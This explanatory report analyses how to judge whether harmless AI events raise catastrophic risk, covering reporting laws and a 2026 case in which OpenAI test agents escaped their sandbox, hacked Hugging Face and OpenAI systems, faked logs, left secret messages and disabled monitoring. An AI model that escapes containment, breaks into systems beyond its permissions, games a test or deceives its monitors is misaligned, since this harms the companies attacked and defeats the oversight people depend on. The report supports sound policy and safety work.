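# Judging whether an AI event raised catastrophic risk when no harm followed

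## What it means for a harmless event to raise risk

A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. Some near misses with artificial intelligence (AI) are relevant to catastrophic risk, which is the chance of mass death or comparable damage over a stated period. Developers and regulators then have no losses to count when they judge whether that chance went up, and by how much.

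In one hypothetical case, a thief copies the file that contains a company's most capable AI model, and a year later nobody has found any sign of its use. In a second case, AI programs taking a security test break out of their closed test environment and enter computers they have no permission to access before people stop them. Something like this happened in July 2026, when models belonging to the developer OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, described the immediate consequences as limited.

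*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines most of the terms needed to describe these cases. The thief's file holds the model's weights, which are numbers set by training. They fix how strongly the parts of the network connect and so largely determine its output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its day. An AI agent is a system that uses tools and takes actions, such as creating files or working on the web, to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. Safeguards are measures meant to keep a system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons.

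A sandbox limits what an AI system can affect outside it, often by cutting off the internet. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) also requires a sandbox to have monitoring, a means of intervening and a way of capturing evidence. A capability evaluation tests which tasks a model can perform and how well. It does not measure risk, because a model may be able to do something dangerous that nobody with access to it wants done. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) criticize developers who treat test scores as measures of risk.

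The theft is a weight leak, the loss of weights to someone not authorized to hold them. The breakout is a control failure, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operator set. Three more terms come from the study of accidents. A barrier is anything that can stop an event from going further, such as a sandbox, a monitor, or a person who refuses. A precursor is an event that completes part of a known path to an accident. The baseline is what an analyst compares the event with, usually the same world without the event. Some events are both near misses and precursors, but an agent that almost wipes a hospital's billing records has produced a near miss that is hardly a precursor to mass death.

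### Raising risk and revealing it

An event raises risk when it changes the world so that catastrophe becomes more likely than it would otherwise have been. If E is the event and C is a catastrophe within the chosen period, the condition is

P(C | E) > P(C | no E),

with everything else held the same. That proviso carries a lot of weight. A falling barometer also goes with a higher chance of storms, and nobody thinks the barometer causes them. The comparison has to be between two worlds with the same model, the same company and the same criminals, which differ only in whether the event took place. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, borrow a test from law for a similar purpose: but for the model, would the harm have occurred? The same test works with the event in the model's place.

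An event reveals risk when it changes only what people know. The danger was there the day before, and their estimate of it was too low. Some invented numbers show how far an estimate can move while the world stays put. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is prone to breaking out of sandboxes. If the model is prone, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 100 in a million; if not, it is 1 in a million. The developer's overall estimate is the weighted average, 10.9 in a million. Now the model breaks out during a test. A prone model would do so in half of such tests and any other model in 5% of them, so by Bayes' rule the chance that this model is prone rises from 10% to about 53%:

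(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53.

The breakout raises the estimate of catastrophic risk to about 53 in a million, almost five times what it was. It did not change the true risk, which was already either 100 or 1 in a million. An honest estimate must also be able to fall, and this one would have dropped to about 6.5 in a million if the test had passed without incident.

A weight leak mainly raises risk, because it gives more people access to a capability and the developer can't guarantee that every copy will be deleted. A control failure mainly reveals risk that was already there. Once staff have stopped the agents and repaired the sandbox, the world is much as it was, except that people now know what the model will do. The actual risk may even be lower than before the failure, although people are right to raise their estimates of it well above what they were.

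Many events both change the world and reveal existing risks. A theft of weights also shows that the company's security was weaker than its managers believed, so everything else on the same machines was less secure too. A breakout also changes the world if the agents copy passwords or their own weights to an outside server before anyone stops them. If they copy their weights, the control failure includes a weight leak. An assessor has to separate what such an event changed from what it revealed, because the changes need to be contained, while the revelations call for correcting earlier judgments, including those about other models that the same company built in the same way and that have not misbehaved yet.

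### Baseline, period and kind of catastrophe

We can judge whether an event raised risk only after specifying what we are comparing it with, over what period, and for which catastrophe. In a hypothetical theft, again with invented numbers, the stolen model would help a skilled group build a weapon that starts an epidemic, a project of about three years. The model cannot operate for long without human help. That same week, a rival developer happens to publish an equally capable model for anyone to download.

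| Compared with | Period | Catastrophe | Chance without the theft, per million | Chance with it, per million | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world before that week, with no rival model | 5 years | Engineered epidemic | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| The world before that week, with no rival model | 1 year | Engineered epidemic | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| The world with the rival's model in it | 5 years | Engineered epidemic | 400 | 400 | 0 |
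| The world before that week, with no rival model | 5 years | AI system beyond all human control | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The length of the assessment period matters because harm takes time. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would suit the yearly business cycle, but note that work on a biological weapon may take several years and so fall outside it. A short period is easier to assess, but it will miss the slow projects that a leak of model weights might help.

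The kind of catastrophe matters because a model that helps cause one kind may be useless for another. The number of scenarios a risk limit covers also matters, since a limit that covers fewer should be lower. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, where regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million. A rise of 20 in a million would use up two-thirds of one of the old limits but only a fifth of the new one.

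The baseline causes the most trouble. The usual baseline is the same world without the event. By that rule, the theft in the table added no risk, because the rival was going to publish an equivalent model anyway. The rival's publication added none either, because the thief already had an equivalent. Neither event counts as raising risk under this but-for test, yet the chance of an epidemic has risen from 100 to 400 in a million. A real case would be less tidy, since a thief and the general public are different users, but the pattern is serious. Koessler and colleagues worry about a version of it in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

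The field uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk added beyond what people could already do with other available tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models whose weights developers deliberately publish, treats the net added risk as minimal where a model replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. By the same reasoning, the theft of a model adds little risk if the thief could have downloaded a similar one.

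Developers do not agree on which baseline to use. Ziosi and colleagues found that they use human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and their competitors' models. They warn that a baseline that moves with the industry can hide a rise in total risk, because each step looks small compared with the last. In a hypothetical case, ten successive increases of 10% would multiply the starting risk by about 2.6. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same problem and argues against comparing a new model with every model in circulation, because some of those already lack adequate safeguards and can do significant harm.

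Marginal risk is still the right measure of what a single event did, but it isn't enough on its own. An assessor who reports an increase of zero should also report the total risk.

### Absolute and relative increase

A tenfold rise in risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 adds 9 in a million. Doubling a risk of 1 in 100 adds more than a thousand times as much. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want increases stated in absolute terms. They give the example that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

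A multiple is useful, but it isn't enough on its own to settle a decision. An assessor may have good grounds for thinking that a leak made one step of an attack three times as likely to succeed, and have no idea how likely the attack was to begin with. The assessor can then honestly report only "three times an unknown number". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls on developers to state the most risk they will accept as a probability and a severity of harm, and nobody can check a multiple alone against such a limit.

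Even a tiny risk can be unacceptable. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, regulators in various industries and countries accept a yearly chance of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion for accidents that kill 1,000 people. If the tenfold rise above were in the yearly chance of a disaster on that scale, it would start at the most lenient of those levels, 1 in a million, and end at 1 in 100,000. That is still below the 1 in 10,000 that British regulators call unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances.

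A material increase in risk is one large enough to trigger a duty or a decision, and somebody has to state the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* defines a "substantial" increase as one greater than detectable. That may work for test scores, where a difference shows up in the data, but it helps little with the yearly chance of a catastrophe, because no one could detect a rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 by counting catastrophes.

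### Quiet outcomes and alarming behavior

The absence of harm is weak evidence that an event was safe, partly because the outcome can depend on where and when the event happens. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a near miss as an unplanned and unacceptable event that caused no loss but could have done so under different conditions or in a different environment. Booth likewise says that the July breakout could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid.

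The conditional probability of catastrophe is the chance that an event of a given kind ends in catastrophe, given what had already failed. If that probability were 1 in 100, an invented figure that would be frighteningly high, ten such events in a row would still pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time. A company that has had ten harmless breakouts has therefore learned very little about whether the probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

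A leak may also lead to harm later. The thief may be waiting, or may lack a skill that a partner will later provide. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison made on the day of release does not establish how much downstream harm may follow, and recommends testing a model again when it gains tools or further training. A stolen model can gain both without its developer knowing.

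Records of AI incidents are also not good enough to rely on. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions of an AI incident and finds that they disagree about near misses. The public AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counts only those that led to it. Mature high-risk industries look for near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. If few events are on record, that may be partly because nobody wrote them down.

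Alarming behavior can make an event seem to raise risk more than it did. After the July breakout, some people said the agent had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), disagreed, saying that the agent had a task and cheated at it. Others called the episode a loss of control, but Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for systems outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that this wording excludes cases where people regain control easily.

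These corrections are fair, but they do not make the event free of risk. A system that goes through other people's computers to cheat can do damage without malice. Whether it could do catastrophic damage depends on the barriers still in its way, and how dramatic its behavior looks is a poor guide to those barriers. A chatbot that makes lurid threats against its user but has no tools or access to anything may have no path to catastrophe. A wrong setting that lets any employee download a frontier model's weights is less dramatic but could matter much more.

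## What the law asks about events without harm

In California, a company may have to report an AI event that caused no harm if the event shows that catastrophic risk has increased. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident.

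### California's definitions

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Fifty casualties is far fewer than mass death, so a risk can be catastrophic under the statute even if most people wouldn't call it that.

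The definition excludes risk from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a broadly trained AI model. This works as a marginal-risk test whose baseline doesn't change when AI companies release more of these models. A developer can cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's chatbot. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't apply to an agent that breaks into computers.

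A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

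Only the deception clause covers events without harm. A developer must report an agent that escapes its control and breaks one person's wrist, but has no duty to report the theft of the world's most capable model's weights as such if the thief has not yet hurt anyone with them. This is backwards as a guide to catastrophic risk, because the theft could raise that risk far more.

Legislators knew that they were narrowing the law. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from the week before the bill's final passage, lists the changes that the bill's backers made to answer opponents. One change limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

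A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot look up what a developer has filed.

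### The deception clause, word by word

The clause applies only if every part of it is satisfied. It begins with "a frontier model", so the AI must do the deceiving. A thief who lies to a security guard does not count. A weight leak could fall under the clause only if the model deceived its developer, for example to get its own weights out.

SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques". An agent that writes false entries in its own activity log is being deceptive on almost any reading. An agent that uses access someone left open probably is not, even if its developer would have objected. The deception must also be directed against the developer, and specifically against its controls or monitoring. An agent that uses a stolen password to log in to another company's server is being deceptive, but toward that company rather than its developer.

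The law's exception for evaluations covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer. A test of hacking skill has a different purpose. People often describe the exception as broader than this. For example, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a news report from July 2026, stated that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exception has a sensible aim, because a company that had to report every time its own deception tests succeeded would have a reason to run fewer of them.

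The hardest phrase to interpret is "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute gives no figure for "materially". Because it already defines catastrophic risk as a material risk, a literal reading requires a material increase in a risk that was already material. The statute also gives no baseline for "increased", so the comparison could be with the risk the day before the event, the risk from the company's previous model, or what the company believed the risk to be.

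The word "demonstrates" leaves unclear whether an event must increase risk or only reveal it. The invented developer's estimate of catastrophic risk rose after its model broke out of a sandbox, although the true risk had not changed. If revealing an underestimated danger is enough, a deceptive breakout of that kind is a strong candidate for reporting. If the event must itself have increased the risk, there may be nothing to report. The wording fits the first reading better, because a model's deception is usually evidence of a risk and only sometimes a cause of it, but a company's lawyers could defend the stricter reading.

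### The Hugging Face case

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the clause to the July breakout, in which OpenAI's agents left a closed test and entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the test's answers. They considered it debatable whether the agents had used deception. The agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information, but they may simply have used every means available, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they had done. Arnold and Llerena thought the exception for evaluations arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment, not to elicit an attack on a real company.

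They thought the increase in risk was the hardest part to satisfy. They wrote that the agents' skill at hacking does make them more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI. The breakout had caused little financial loss and no injuries, far short of the mass harm in the statute. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

The state agreed with that conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, which quotes no reason. The legislators' background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits the deception clause, so anyone who relied on it would have dismissed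 the hack at once.

Later in August, an independent investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs and left secret messages for one another, as Mission Local reports. Faking a log is a very clear example of subverting monitoring, so the deception part of the case is much stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote or when Snow testified.

The remaining question is whether the hack increased the risk, and Arnold and Llerena's reasoning on this is only partly convincing. The lack of injuries cannot count for much, because the clause is meant to cover events without harm. The hack also resembles two of the three kinds of conduct in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, though it lacked their scale. Whether it qualified therefore depends on how likely such a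 breakout is to injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and on whether that probability is materially higher than some baseline. SB 53 prescribes no method for estimating it.

The clause's deception requirement may exclude other recent events. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the company had found three cases in which its models entered the systems of real organizations during tests. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), she said that someone had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake and that the models believed they were still in the exercise. If so, the models deceived nobody, and the clause does not apply, regardless of how much the cases reveal about risk.

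An episode that OpenAI disclosed in October seems closer to what the law covers. Agents that the company was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to a state lawsuit described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If the agents did this in ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The company would only have to decide whether the agents used deception and whether the episode demonstrated a material increase in risk.

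### Does the law require the answer before the report?

Arnold and Llerena object more generally that it often takes more information to tell whether an incident points to greater risk, or even whether it involved deception. They argue that reports are supposed to supply that information, so the law should not make it a condition of reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives their objection some support. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and lists ensuring that enough information is reported on serious incidents as one of the things California still has to do.

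The objection is weaker for deception than for risk. The duty to report falls on the developer, which has the logs and can question its staff and rerun the model. It can usually find out whether an agent falsified a record, even if the public and the state cannot. A single company has more difficulty establishing that catastrophic risk increased, because that depends partly on how often similar events happen at its competitors and how well the rest of the world could withstand a larger attack.

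The 15-day deadline makes this worse because it starts only when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and a deceptive act without harm isn't one until it demonstrates increased risk. A company that has not assessed the risk can say it has not discovered an incident. The reporting provision does not require an assessment, so a company that investigates less may have less to report. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar incentive wherever a reporting duty depends on risk assessments with no minimum standard.

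The state also cannot easily check a company's decision that an event was not reportable, because it may never hear of the event. Members of the public can file reports too, but they usually know even less. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The totals show how many such events a company can know about when the public does not, though they do not show that any were reportable. According to Boone, OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over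 a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports.

There is still a reasonable case for a narrow trigger. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Misbehavior in tests is also common. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite the research organization METR, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every deceptive act in a test were reportable, officials would have to search through many trivial cases of cheating to find the few that matter.

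The state has other ways to learn of harmless events. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to the reporting portal page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. SB 53 also protects certain employees who warn the Attorney General of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A broader bill might not have become law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was meant to be both meaningful and something the governor would sign.

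These arguments justify some filter, but not one that depends on a judgment about catastrophic risk. An official can recognize that someone has stolen a model's weights, or that an agent has entered another company's computers, without estimating a probability. Such events are also few enough for a state agency to read about, since 80 short reports would not overwhelm it. The summaries of internal risk assessments are a poor substitute for these reports, because no particular incident triggers them and the company can propose its own reasonable schedule. Even OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

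### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York came close to adopting a broader rule. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that its legislature passed in June 2025 defined safety incidents to include a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorized use. Such an event counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

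Sidhu and colleagues describe that version as tied to these thresholds of harm, but the tie was loose because an event only had to be evidence of greater risk. A theft of weights that harmed no one could have qualified, as could a breakout that involved no deception. The increase in risk did not have to be material, but a developer would still have had to judge whether risk had gone up, so Arnold and Llerena's objection would apply here too.

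California's vetoed SB 1047 used a similar list, but it covered incidents that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. That wording fits events that raise risk better than events that only reveal it. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack.

Sidhu and colleagues note that New York amended the RAISE Act to adopt California's definition before the act took effect. The amendment dropped the requirement to report weight leaks that have hurt nobody. The final act, which applies from January 1, 2027, does have a better reporting deadline. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore cannot put off the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion, but the duty to report still depends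 on grounds to believe that risk has materially increased. Penalties for failing to report are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena, so it also leaves out weight leaks that have hurt nobody.

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk AI systems have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report the rest. The definition does not cover near misses, although its list of harms is longer than California's. A breakout that exposed personal data might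 count as a breach of rights even if nobody was hurt.

The same act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, sets deadlines for these reports. Signatories have five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights, even by the model itself. The act's own definition of a serious incident does not include such breaches, so a company could argue that a harmless theft of weights does not qualify, but it would then have to explain why the code sets a deadline for reporting one. A company that follows the code as written may have to tell the EU within five days about a theft that it never has to report in California.

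The table applies each rule to five hypothetical events. Several of the entries are interpretations that no court has tested.

| Event | California, Illinois and New York's final text | New York's 2025 version | EU AI Act's "serious incident" | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and has not used them | No | Yes, if it is evidence of increased risk | No | Yes |
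| Agents leave a test and enter another company's computers, without deceiving their developer | No | Yes, if it is evidence of increased risk | Only if a listed harm follows | Probably, as a cyberattack |
| The same agents also falsify their logs to evade monitoring | Only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, if it is evidence of increased risk | Only if a listed harm follows | Probably, as a cyberattack |
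| A model deceives its monitors in a test designed to elicit deception | No | Unlikely | No | No |
| An agent escapes its developer's control and breaks someone's wrist | Yes | Only if it is evidence of increased risk | Only if the injury counts as serious | Only if the injury counts as serious |

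## Establishing what happened

To judge how much the July breakout revealed about catastrophic risk, an assessor needs to know what the agents did, why they did it and what stopped them. Outsiders knew very little of this when OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, 2026. According to Arnold and Llerena's summary, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper asked how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how much the models and their safeguards differed from the versions the public uses, and how much effort it took to stop the agents.

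The answers can greatly raise or lower an estimate of the risk. An escape through an access point that somebody left unsecured is mostly evidence about the company's security, while an escape through several previously unknown software flaws is also evidence about what the model can do. If the test pushed the agents hard toward cheating, their behavior is weaker evidence of how they would act in ordinary use.

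Arnold and Llerena add questions about how the developer detected the breach, whether it had earlier warnings, how soon it told the victims, and what protections it will have when testing restarts. The checklist includes these questions, along with what the system reached, which barriers held, and the state of the records.

| Fact to establish | Why the risk estimate depends on it |
|---|---|
| What the system reached, and what it could have reached with the same access | This limits how bad the outcome could have been |
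| Which barriers failed and which held | Only the ones that held stood between this event and a worse one |
| How long it ran before anyone noticed, and then before anyone stopped it | A longer run leaves more time for harm |
| Who noticed, and how | A monitor that worked may work again, but a lucky discovery may not |
| How soon the developer told the victims | Victims who know what happened can limit the damage |
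| What people told the system to do, and how it expected to be scored | Strong pressure to cheat makes the behavior less typical |
| Which safeguards were off | This affects whether the same thing could happen in a public product |
| What warnings came first | A missed warning is a weakness in the organization, which a software repair won't fix |
| Whether it could happen again | Some of the risk may remain after the repairs |
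| How complete and reliable the records are | This limits confidence in every other answer |

### From the first warnings to disclosure

Two long accounts of the incident came out on August 26. The company's own *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers events from April to late July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), concentrates on a single week. Two of the three work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Fortune (2026) gives the two reports' lengths as 37 and 91 pages.

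The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters, the flag, as proof. They ran in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, an internet-connected store that OpenAI hosted for them. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

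| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. More notes follow, and they grow into a message board. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, a team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. |
| June 26 | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator control of Artifactory. |
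| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and find the message board. On-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop the run. |
| July 4–6 | Heavy use by the agents makes Artifactory fail. Responders discover the administrator-level break-in, block the route and rebuild the service, which erases the message board. |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests. |
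| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face locks them out on July 13. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| July 19 | Agents take control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. An alert leads staff to stop the test. |
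| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

The June 27 decision is one of the most important facts in the case. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the monitoring tool worked and the responders identified the right test, but the run continued. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not see the significance of the message board, although other staff had known about the board since May. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Rebuilding Artifactory dealt with the flaw the agents had used, but it did nothing to ensure that the right people would hear about a problem when other staff learned of it.

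How long the event ran unnoticed depends on where the count starts. OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the test came 11 days after the agents returned to the internet on July 8, and 54 days after they first gained internet access in May, though some staff had seen part of the activity before that alert. Accounts also differ on the length of the attack. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, while *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary, gives roughly four and a half days for the same number of actions. The longer figure presumably includes the preparations. An assessor should give the start and end points along with any duration.

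The account of who noticed the attack also changed. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The August report shows that Hugging Face had cut the agents off and published its disclosure before OpenAI's alert of July 19. That alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems after July 13, the company might not have learned of its role until Hugging Face traced the attack back to it. OpenAI's monitoring therefore looks considerably weaker than it did in July.

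Staff began shutting down the test at 17:37 UTC on July 19, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, the agents read 956 secrets (stored passwords and keys) and gained administrator control of a group of machines. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, then found one more version still in use and shut it down on July 29.

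### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 servers that process datasets and took full control of at least one machine. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They copied four private collections of source code and some private datasets, and obtained credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. They proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but it never became part of a product.

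The agents also used accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI's update of July 28. One was a customer's workspace on the cloud provider Modal, from which they launched much of the attack. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its site. The company wrote this three days after locking the agents out, while it was still checking whether they had reached partner or customer data. An assessor should record such a statement as "not found by July 16" and look for a later one before concluding that no tampering occurred.

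The account is least complete about OpenAI's own systems. The 956 secrets included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not say in its report whether any of the secrets could have let the agents copy model weights. If so, the control failure also came close to being a weight leak.

Several barriers failed. The sandbox's network limits stopped direct connections but not indirect ones through Artifactory, where the separation between agents also failed. The repairs made in early July held for about two days. The evidence on Casper's question about the sandbox is mixed. The agents needed skill to find previously unknown flaws, but OpenAI had also left most of its controls open to bypass through a single shared service, and it had restarted the tests a few days after learning that agents had taken over that service.

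Hugging Face's own security was the barrier that clearly held. The company detected the intrusion, revoked the credentials and locked the agents out. Refusal by the agents themselves was a less obvious barrier. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the others for consent. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it. But the agent that vetoed it had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and opened the way into the company's servers, so this barrier is not very reliable.

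The attack also slowed at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including several that were coordinating it. Nobody has publicly explained why. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. If that process was a limit OpenAI had set, and it worked as intended, it counts as a barrier. If an unrelated crash stopped the agents, it was luck, and the next group may not be interrupted.

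### Instructions, incentives and missing safeguards

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw and said they would fail if they tried anything else. But OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of the tasks were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also given many agents very large reasoning budgets, and agents that worked harder were more likely to join the board.

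The agents did not need what they were looking for. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, says that within four hours they had developed a general way to produce the flags. They could have submitted these flags and passed, but they believed, from reading the published paper on ExploitGym, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check. The company says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents did all this without improving their scores.

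OpenAI calls the episode an outlier that required impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents all at once. That is a fair reason to expect such attacks to be rare in ordinary use. But the test brought out tendencies the model already had. OpenAI's own review of the model's training found that attempts to probe restricted systems had become more common as training went on, as had the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication. In some cases, the training had rewarded the model for cheating.

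Several safeguards were missing. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hacking requests to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that its public products use, and no second model reviewed their riskier actions. In later tests, OpenAI found that the ChatGPT setup could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

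These results make a repeat by a public product look less likely, but they are preliminary, and OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on June 27 no one did. To address this, OpenAI now requires staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The results are less reassuring about internal research, where developers run their strongest models, often with fewer protections.

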